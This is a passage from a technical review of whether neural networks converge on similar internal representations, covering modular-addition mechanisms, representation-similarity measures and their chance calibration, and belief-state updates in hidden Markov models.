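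Something similar happens in trained networks. The same researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with final vectors of only two entries. Trucks and automobiles were consistently neighbours, but one training run put trucks between automobiles and ships, and another put them between automobiles and horses. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 and a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they performed almost equally well without producing nearly equal outputs. Having only two dimensions also limits which of the ten clusters can be neighbours, in a way that having a thousand might not.

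In a second experiment, networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units classified points in a plane by their angle. Among networks that reached 90 percent accuracy, the wider ones had more similar outputs and representations. This suggests that training large networks favours shared solutions even though a low loss does not require them.

Models with close output distributions do have similar final representations if the measure of closeness is sensitive enough to improbable outputs. Nielsen and colleagues define a "log-likelihood variance distance", which compares the two models' log-probabilities, rescales them, and measures how much the difference varies across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then a measure of dissimilarity between the final representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of entries in each representation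 vector. The bound is informative only for $\varepsilon$ below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two-entry vectors. It is uninformative for the CIFAR-10 models, which were about 1.55 apart.

In the follow-up paper, Nielsen and colleagues use a simpler measure, the root-mean-square difference between the models' scores, and prove that a small enough value forces a high canonical correlation. In the example with four labels this distance is about 14 when the unembeddings have length 10 and 28 when they have length 20, so it grows as the KL divergence vanishes. A small KL divergence does limit the distance if every output has a probability of at least $\tau$:

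$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. No two realistic language models are close enough for the bound to be useful.

They tested the practical effect with distillation. The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of bird, and a linear probe could also read an attribute such as crest colour from its embeddings. Students that minimised the KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on the classes, but probes recovered the attribute from them scarcely better than chance (3 percent). Students that matched the teacher's scores instead came within about 17 percentage points of the teacher on the attribute. The information was in the scores of improbable classes, to which the KL loss gives little weight. Even though all of these networks had the same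 architecture, similar behaviour did not guarantee that the same information could be decoded from them.

Next-token training minimises cross-entropy, which depends only on a model's output probabilities, so a low loss alone cannot explain why two language models would have similar representations.

### The clock and the pizza

Many different computations can produce the same final vector, so identifiability results don't show how a network computes it. Researchers study mechanisms directly in tasks small enough to reverse-engineer, and modular addition has become the standard one. Given two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, the network must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. The task takes several steps of computation but involves no long sequence.

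Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with $p=59$. One version had ordinary attention. In the other, all attention weights were the same constant, so the network added the vectors for $a$ and $b$. Both could reach perfect accuracy, but the researchers concluded that they used different algorithms.

The version with ordinary attention seemed to use the "clock", which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier:

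1. Place each number on a circle, with $a$ at $(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$. Here $w=2\pi k/p$, and the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie.
2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates, since $\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb=\cos w(a+b)$ and a similar identity gives $\sin w(a+b)$.
3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

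The second step requires multiplication. Attention can provide it, because an attention weight depends on the input and multiplies another quantity that also depends on the input. With constant attention this route is closed, and those networks used the "pizza":

1. Place the numbers on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is $\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$. It lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum.
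3. Double the angle by means of absolute values, using the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$.
4. Score each candidate by $\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$.

On the twelve-hour clock, 10 and 3 lie at 300 and 90 degrees. Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees, and doubling this gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. But the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre. If the two numbers are exactly opposite, as 1 and 7 are, the midpoint is the centre, which has no angle to double. A pizza network avoids this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

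The two algorithms leave different traces. In a pizza, the score of the right answer depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$. "Distance irrelevance" is near 0 when this dependence accounts for most of the variation in that score, and near 1 when it accounts for little. A pizza also responds to a small change in the embedding of $a$ in the same way as to one in the embedding of $b$, whereas in a clock the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Zhong and colleagues reported these results for a typical network of each kind:

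| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of response to $a$ and $b$ | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

For individual circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. The evidence for the angle-doubling step was weaker at the time. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had checked it by listing the layer's outputs for every input, without working out how the layer computes them.

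Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks seemed to combine the two. The data and the task stayed the same, so if this reading is right, a modest change in architecture determined which mechanism developed.

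The circular layout is not universal either. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity and lists seven studies that found it, but only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy met their strict criterion for circular embeddings. For those with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12 percent. In some of the other networks, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left the mechanisms of those networks for later work.

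### One algorithm or two

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of a single abstract algorithm. The algorithm is modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, although neither remainder would be enough alone.

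The networks use waves instead of remainders. A unit that follows a cosine of frequency 11 on the numbers 0 to 65 cannot distinguish between numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6, because 66/11 = 6. It therefore responds to an exact class of numbers, called a coset in group theory. On the numbers 0 to 66, there are 67 numbers, which 11 does not divide evenly, so the unit responds to a looser set with similar spacing, an "approximate coset". Each frequency narrows down the answer, and when the network adds up the scores from several frequencies, the correct sum gets the highest total.

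McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and in plain feedforward networks with one to four layers. In many training configurations, they could replace the units' activity with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy. They also proved that, for modulus $n$, a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the number of frequencies in the trained networks grew at about that rate. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings were an exception, as they learned every available frequency, which would be 29 for $n=59$. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings cut the number to a handful.

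Under this account, the original distinction still holds at a lower level. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features their algorithm uses.

Several of the same researchers later rejected the distinction between the circuits as well. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, start from the finding that a unit in the first layer after attention receives an input close to

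$$\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

The shape of the representation provably depends on how the two phases, $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$, are related. If the phases are equal in every unit, all units that share a frequency depend only on $\cos wa+\cos wb$ and $\sin wa+\sin wb$. These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint used in the pizza algorithm, and they fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the representation needs four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a ring.

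Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In the group of units they examined from each network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation, and the shape was a disc in both. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases were very similar whether attention was ordinary or constant. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

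I find this convincing as a claim about the geometry of the first layer, and it undermines the idea that ordinary attention computes the sum of the angles before that layer. It does not by itself explain why the two original networks responded so differently to changes in $a$ and $b$. The same disc could also feed different later computations, particularly in deeper transformers, where McCracken and colleagues found that some units after the first layer follow the sum directly.

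A further design, which concatenates the two embeddings instead of adding them, did produce a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as part of the same family because a linear projection of the torus gives the disc. But the projection discards information, so no invertible linear map turns one into the other, and they are different representations by the standard of the identifiability theorem.

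### Composing permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine under an associative rule, with an identity element and inverses. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) examines whether networks learn the same algorithm for other groups. Its main example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must give the result of combining them, which, unlike a sum, depends on their order. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses the same task, training on a random 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs and testing on the remaining 8,640. The network has seen every rearrangement in training but none of the test pairs, so it can succeed only by learning the rule.

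Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks map each element $a$ to a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination: $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. (Mathematicians call this mapping a representation, but elsewhere in this report the word refers to activations.) The network would compute this product and then score each candidate $c$ by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, which happens when $c=ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, twice the clock's score.

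In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two of the available kinds of matrix explained 85 percent of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not change the loss. They found similar evidence in both transformers and feedforward networks, across seven groups. But across 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects that differed only in random seed, networks learned different kinds of matrix and different numbers of them. The researchers took these results as support for "weak universality", in which networks share a family of algorithms, and as evidence against "strong universality", in which every network would develop the same features and circuits.

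Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) soon disputed the shared algorithm as well. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects and found circuits that break the problem down using subgroups and their cosets. One such coset contains all the rearrangements that move the first object to the third place. If $b$ does this, and $a$ moves whatever is in the third place to the fifth, then doing $b$ and then $a$ moves the first object to the fifth place. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer, so there is no need to multiply general matrices.

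Two teams may have found different algorithms in such similar networks partly because their descriptions overlap mathematically. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) explains that any action of a group by permutations can be broken down into irreducible matrix representations, the building blocks that Chughtai and colleagues used. For five objects, the action splits into a constant part and the four-dimensional "standard" representation, which was one of the two in their main network. A unit that detects whether the first object moves to the third place is therefore, apart from a constant, a combination of entries of the standard representation's matrix. Under either account, one would expect to find such entries in the activations and to see the network fail without them. Telling the accounts apart requires examining how individual units produce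 the result.

McCracken and colleagues support the coset account and conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group. The evidence so far comes from the two extremes, cyclic groups and full permutation groups, and they acknowledge that they did not explore the groups in between.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Each side in the disputes over modular addition describes an orderly mechanism. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) raises the possibility that a network can produce the right outputs with a disorderly internal structure. Its examples are small networks that each draw one image, taking a pixel's coordinates as input and outputting its colour. The complete image therefore shows the network's behaviour over its whole range of inputs.

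One of these images is a symmetrical skull. One network also represents the symmetry internally, which shows in how the image changes when individual weights are altered. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent to draw the skull usually lack this organisation. They build the left and right sides through two separate pathways, which still interfere with each other. The paper calls this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network represents one principle twice instead of reusing it, and entangled because capabilities that should be independent affect each other.

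*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still behave differently when someone intervenes to change part of the system. Further training also changes a network's weights, so two networks with the same outputs may respond to it differently.

The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, and the skull paper presents fracture in large language models only as a theoretical possibility. It is also unclear how far the result from one orderly skull network generalises. Still, the example shows that two networks can give the same outputs on every input and differ in a way that most people would regard as structural.

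### Levels of description

Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how detailed the comparison is. McCracken and colleagues use David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and its physical implementation. They suggest that earlier studies of modular addition disagreed partly because the studies compared networks at different levels. Clocks and pizzas count as different when compared by the formulas for their scores, but as the same when compared by their first-layer geometry.

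Agreement between networks can become trivial when they are described too abstractly. At the highest level, all accurate networks are the same because they all add correctly, but this is not evidence of convergence. An abstract description is informative only if a network could solve the task without fitting the description. The approximate remainder algorithm meets this condition, since a network could in principle memorise the whole addition table instead. Networks with line-shaped embeddings would be a harder test than those with circular ones.

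The right level of detail also depends on the question. The remainder algorithm explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. But predicting that a network with a single circle will fail on 1 + 7 and succeed on 1 + 2 requires knowing that the network takes a midpoint, and at that level of detail a clock and a pizza are different mechanisms.

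## Measuring internal similarity and ruling out false positives

Researchers have reverse-engineered small networks that do modular (clock-style) addition, but they can't yet fully explain the mechanisms of a large language model. To compare two large models, they usually run the same inputs through both and compute a similarity score from the activations. This score can be high for reasons unrelated to training, and two different scores can rank the same networks in opposite orders.

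### Four measures

Suppose that $n$ inputs go through two networks. The activations at one layer of the first network form a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and $Y$ holds the activations of the second. Subtracting the average from each column removes any constant shift. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the two by linear CKA:

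$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator also equals the sum, over every pair of inputs (including each input paired with itself), of their dot product in $X$ times their dot product in $Y$. CKA is therefore close to 1 when the two networks have the same pattern of large and small dot products.

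Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances. It lists the distance between every two inputs in each network and computes the rank correlation $\rho_S$ of the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\ \{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it fits the other as well as possible, and measures what is left over. In its basic form, both representations must have the same number of units:

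$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F$$

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identity of each input's neighbours. If $N_X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in the first network, and $N_Y(i)$ is the same for the second, then

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

This measure is local when $k$ is small. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which attempts to organise such criteria, connects it to global comparisons. The paper reports that two representations overlap perfectly at every $k$ exactly when they agree on all questions of the form "is the cat closer to the dog or to the cow?", provided that no two distances from the same input are equal.

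The measures differ in what they ignore. The table also includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which produces the mean canonical correlation that Nielsen and colleagues used.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Differences it registers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Unequal stretching |
| RSA | Any change that keeps all distances in the same order | Changes in that order |
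| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection | Unequal stretching, and overall size unless both matrices are rescaled first |
| Neighbour overlap | Any change that leaves each input with the same $k$ neighbours | Changes of neighbour |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Information that no linear map can recover |

A similarity measure can ignore every invertible linear map, on the grounds that a network's next layer can undo such a map. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this kind of measure gives the same score to every representation with at least as many units as there are inputs, if the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent. The scores are the same because a linear map can send those vectors to any targets, including random numbers. With vectors of 4,096 entries, using such a measure to compare networks on 1,000 sentences would be worthless. Kornblith and colleagues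 also point out that scale matters to training, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which activations vary most.

### An example with six words

Imagine three networks, each with a layer of only one unit, and these activations:

| Word | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| cow | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| car | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| bus | 21 | 23 | 21 |
| van | 23 | 21 | 1000 |

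With one unit per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between two columns. For P and Q it is 0.97, because both put the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other. But none of the six words has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap at $k=1$ is 0. For example, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in P and "cow" in Q.

P and R give the opposite result. The van has moved a long way, but its nearest neighbour is still the bus and the other neighbours are also unchanged, so the overlap is 1, while CKA is only 0.29. CKA works with squared quantities, so a single extreme activation can largely determine the score.

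Extreme activations are common in real models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. In layers with such large values, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90 percent of the variation, so CKA between two such layers mostly compares those directions.

### Probes and stitching

A linear probe tests for one piece of information at a time. If probes can detect plurals in two networks, both networks contain information that distinguishes plurals, at least for the words tested, but in one of them that information may be only a final "s". A probe with thousands of weights can also fit a few hundred examples by chance, so researchers should measure its accuracy on new examples and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Even a probe that beats this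 baseline doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter runs an input through the early layers of one network, converts the activations with a trained affine map, and feeds the result into the later layers of a second network. Neither network's weights change. If the combination performs almost as well as the second network alone, the first network's representation must contain the information those later layers need, in a form that an affine map can convert for them.

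Stitching can still overstate similarity, because the map is trained on the task. Suppose the first network has already separated ten classes of picture. The map then only has to send each class to a region that the second network classifies as that class. The stitched network would be just as accurate even if the two networks arranged the pictures within each class quite differently.

A stricter version trains the map to reproduce the second network's activations, then tests how the converted activations affect that network's output. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small networks to convert hidden states between pairs of language models. For three pairs of ordinary decoder transformers, the converted state of a new question was closest to the target model's own state for that question in 45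 to 50 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for guessing among the 20 questions. The study then inserted converted states into the target model while it generated text. For Qwen2-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, the generated text matched the inserted question in 23.3 percent of 30 trials, and never when the state came from an unrelated question. For the two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target, it never matched, although the conversion had worked equally well. The positive result is only just statistically significant, and the failures may be due to the choice of layer or to Mistral's reduced numerical precision. Even so, closely matching activations did not always have the same effect on behaviour.

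### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways unrelated representations can get high similarity scores. One depends on the width of the networks and the other on their depth.

To see the effect of width, fill $X$ and $Y$ with independent random numbers of variance 1. Each entry of the matrix $X^{\top}Y/(n-1)$ averages zero, but its square averages $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_Xd_Y$ entries, where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the two widths, so after centring

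$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\frac{X^{\top}Y}{n-1}\right\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_Xd_Y}{n-1}$$

For two networks of width $d$ compared on $n$ inputs, CKA's chance score is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and vectors of 4,096 entries. Ignoring the chance terms in the denominator gives a score of order $d/n$. Chance scores are inflated because CKA pairs each input with itself. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space have large dot products with themselves but are nearly at right angles to one another, and CKA counts this pattern as agreement. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave like vectors with fewer entries and the inflation is smaller.

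The problem also occurs when the networks are related. Gröger and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA between two noisy copies of a common signal approaches 1 as the width grows, even if its true value is, say, 0.25.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. For unrelated representations, the neighbours in one network are a random draw of $k$ from the $n-1$ other inputs, so the expected overlap is

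$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{overlap}_k]=\frac{k}{n-1}$$

This is about 0.0098 for $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, however wide the networks are.

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models have more pairs that could score highly by chance, with 1,024 pairs for two 32-layer models and 6,400 for two 80-layer models. Under mild assumptions, the expected best score among $M$ unrelated pairs is at most $\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ its spread and $C$ a constant. The growth is slow, but larger models are usually deeper and wider, so the errors from depth and width both make similarity seem to rise with scale.

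Gröger and colleagues correct both with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations for one input face the other model's activations for an unrelated one. Use the same shuffle in all of its layers.
3. Recompute the scores for every pair of layers and again keep the highest. Repeat with a few hundred shuffles.
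4. Sort all these maxima together with $T$, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold $c$.
5. Report the calibrated score

$$T_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and perfect similarity remains 1. Step 3 has to repeat the search for the best layers, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best leaves some of the inflation in place, as their simulations confirmed.

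### The 204 pairs

Gröger and colleagues applied this test to data behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that different kinds of models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. The data consist of 1,024 pictures with captions. Twelve language models process the captions and 17 vision models process the pictures, which makes 204 pairs. For each measure, the researchers calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability.

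| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an analytical bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that capable models converge in their local neighbourhoods, with little evidence of convergence in global geometry. But all 204 pairs remained significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the global similarity was real but no longer clearly increased with capability. The correlation of 0.45 is also not negligible, though the figure of −0.01 suggests that it may not be robust. The original case for the hypothesis had not depended on CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes the hypothesis's proponents as having seen only "a very weak trend"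 with that measure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two respects at once. CKA is global and depends on the size of similarities, while neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores the size of similarities. For each network, it connects all the inputs in a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links the two trees share. On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, this score also tended to rise with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

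They then reduced the weight of any shared neighbour or link whose length differed between the networks. When a 10 percent difference in length cut the weight to about 0.39, the local measure kept 39 percent of its value and the global measure kept 35 percent. At stricter settings, both measures fell further and the rise with capability flattened.

The tree is partly a local measure because, if no two distances are equal, it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, so a high correlation with neighbour overlap is unsurprising. The finding about distances is stronger, and it agrees with one of Gröger and colleagues' tests, in which a version of CKA sensitive to exact distances between close neighbours fell to about zero after calibration. These vision and language models agree far more on which inputs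 are neighbours than on how far apart they are.

### Trained and untrained networks

Shuffling gives the score two networks would get if their inputs were unrelated. Untrained networks provide a stricter comparison, because they process the same inputs and may be similar for that reason alone. For example, two nearly identical pictures will produce similar activations in the first layer of almost any network, whatever its weights.

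In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that similarities among the input pictures can distort CKA scores. They compared the first layers of image classifiers, making two random networks by adding different noise to all the weights of a trained one. CKA was 0.99 between the random networks but only 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on other pictures. They then used regression to estimate how much of each network's pattern of similarities followed from the similarity of the raw pictures, and subtracted that part. The scores became 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the order one would expect.

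Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero for unrelated random networks given the same inputs. But those inputs were Gaussian noise, which lacks the clusters and near-duplicates found in collections of pictures or sentences.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared trained and untrained language models. They used 16 instruction-tuned models, all transformers, from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models were given 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations to complete). The main analysis leaves out the two largest models and averages over the 91 pairs of the other 14, using the activations at the last token of each prompt.

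Untrained versions of the models were more alike than the trained ones, with a mean CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Usama and Chang infer that models with similar architectures start out similar and that training then makes them diverge. If so, much of the similarity found in earlier studies came from architecture rather than learning.

Other comparisons point in different directions. Cárdenas Piepereit tested one pair, Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5, and the answer depended on the measure.

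| Study | Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Usama and Chang | Neighbour overlap | 0.435 | 0.592 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.013–0.015 | 0.81–0.82 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Procrustes similarity | 0.11–0.12 | 0.95 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Neighbour overlap | 0.18–0.30 | 0.05–0.06 |

*The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained image encoders were 30 to 100 times more aligned than untrained ones on both of its measures, one of which was CKA.

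Chance probably accounts for part of the high CKA between untrained language models. With 800 inputs and vectors of 4,000 entries, the rough formula $d/(n+d)$ gives 0.83 for unrelated representations, and Usama and Chang don't correct their scores for this. Cárdenas Piepereit used a few dozen words and vectors of several hundred entries, which raises the chance score further. Training can also lower CKA by creating a few extreme activations, as in network R, which is how Cárdenas Piepereit explains the reversed order.

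Neither effect explains why Usama and Chang found the same order with neighbour overlap, where the chance level is around 1 percent, so that result is harder to dismiss. It may reflect the prompts, which differ in format, length and wording. Prompts that share these features may be neighbours in any network, trained or not. The choice of layers could matter too. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 for the middle layers of the trained models, which is higher than the untrained figure, and they do not state which layers went into the averages of 0.864 and 0.612. The claim that training makes language models less alike needs a calibrated, layer-by-layer comparison before readers can place much confidence in it.

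### Does the shared structure affect the answers?

Usama and Chang also argue that models share a way of encoding questions but not a way of reasoning about them. Part of their evidence is that CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. But late layers prepare scores for each model's own vocabulary, so they might diverge even if the reasoning were the same.

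Their causal test concerns information about correctness. They trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would get a problem right, and then applied the probe to a second model. It was correct 66 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have given 62.9 percent, so the shared signal is weak. (The models' activation vectors also differ in length, and the paper does not explain how a probe for one was made to fit another.)

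Next, they removed the directions that the probe relied on. If $V$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the operation replaces each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged. Only 1.5 percent of the models' answers changed. That test used problems that all 14 models had solved, of which there were five. In a larger version, with problems that at least ten models had solved, the average over eight models was 5.5 percent, with a range from 3 to 7. Usama and Chang call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has almost no effect on the answer.

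This conclusion is reasonable for the directions they removed, but not for shared structure in general. A signal that predicts whether an answer will be right might only reflect how difficult the question is, without helping to produce the answer. Removing it would then change few answers even if the models solved the problem in exactly the same way. The test also used problems that most models solve easily, where a small disturbance is least likely to change the answer, and a model may hold the same information in directions that the probe did not use. A better test would remove the structure that the models share most strongly, such as the directions that contribute most to CKA, and compare the effect with that of removing equally large random directions.

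Usama and Chang found that switching off a single attention head could change up to 63 percent of a model's answers. They acknowledge that this disrupts the computation broadly, so the result shows that the head matters but not that shared information passes through it.

### Standards of evidence

These considerations suggest six standards for a claim that two networks have converged, roughly in order of difficulty. They concern whether the similarity is real and important, not what caused it.

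1. The similarity is above chance. The score has to exceed what shuffled inputs produce after the same search for the best layers.
2. It is above the level of untrained networks with the same architectures, on the same inputs and by the same measure. Any similarity that exists before training cannot be a result of training.
3. It is stable across measures. CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree legitimately, since they test different levels, but two measures of the same level should agree. The result should also survive changes in the number of neighbours and inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend in neighbour overlap weakened when the set of inputs grew.
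4. It appears in independently trained models, with separate starting weights and no common base model or teacher. For a claim about architectures, some of them must be recurrent networks or state-space models.
5. The networks use it. Altering the shared structure should change the outputs of both networks in the way that the proposed explanation implies, and by more than a random change of the same size.
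6. Someone predicted it in advance. With many layers, measures and sets of inputs to choose from, a researcher can usually find some similarity afterwards. Cárdenas Piepereit fixed the criteria for the insertion test before running it, but chose neighbour overlap as the main measure of alignment only after CKA had put the untrained networks ahead. That choice may well be right, but a prediction made before seeing either score would be stronger evidence.

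## What a good sequence predictor must keep track of

The hardest of these standards requires a prediction made in advance, and the theory of optimal prediction supplies one. The theory starts from the source of the data rather than the network, because the source determines which facts about the past help to predict the future. A network that loses any of these facts will eventually predict worse than it could. If every good predictor has to keep them, a transformer and an LSTM trained on the same source should share at least this information.

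### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a source that is always in one of several states, which an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state or stays where it is, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. One matrix for each token $x$ describes the whole process:

$$T^{(x)}_{ij}=\Pr(x,\,s_j\mid s_i)$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $s_i$ emits $x$ and moves to $s_j$. An observer who knows these matrices but sees only the tokens can still work out the belief state, written here as a row vector $\eta$ with one probability for each hidden state. After the observer sees token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

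$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability the observer gave to $x$, and dividing by it makes the new entries sum to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the update with the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its states are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, and in that order the matrices are

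$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\ \tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

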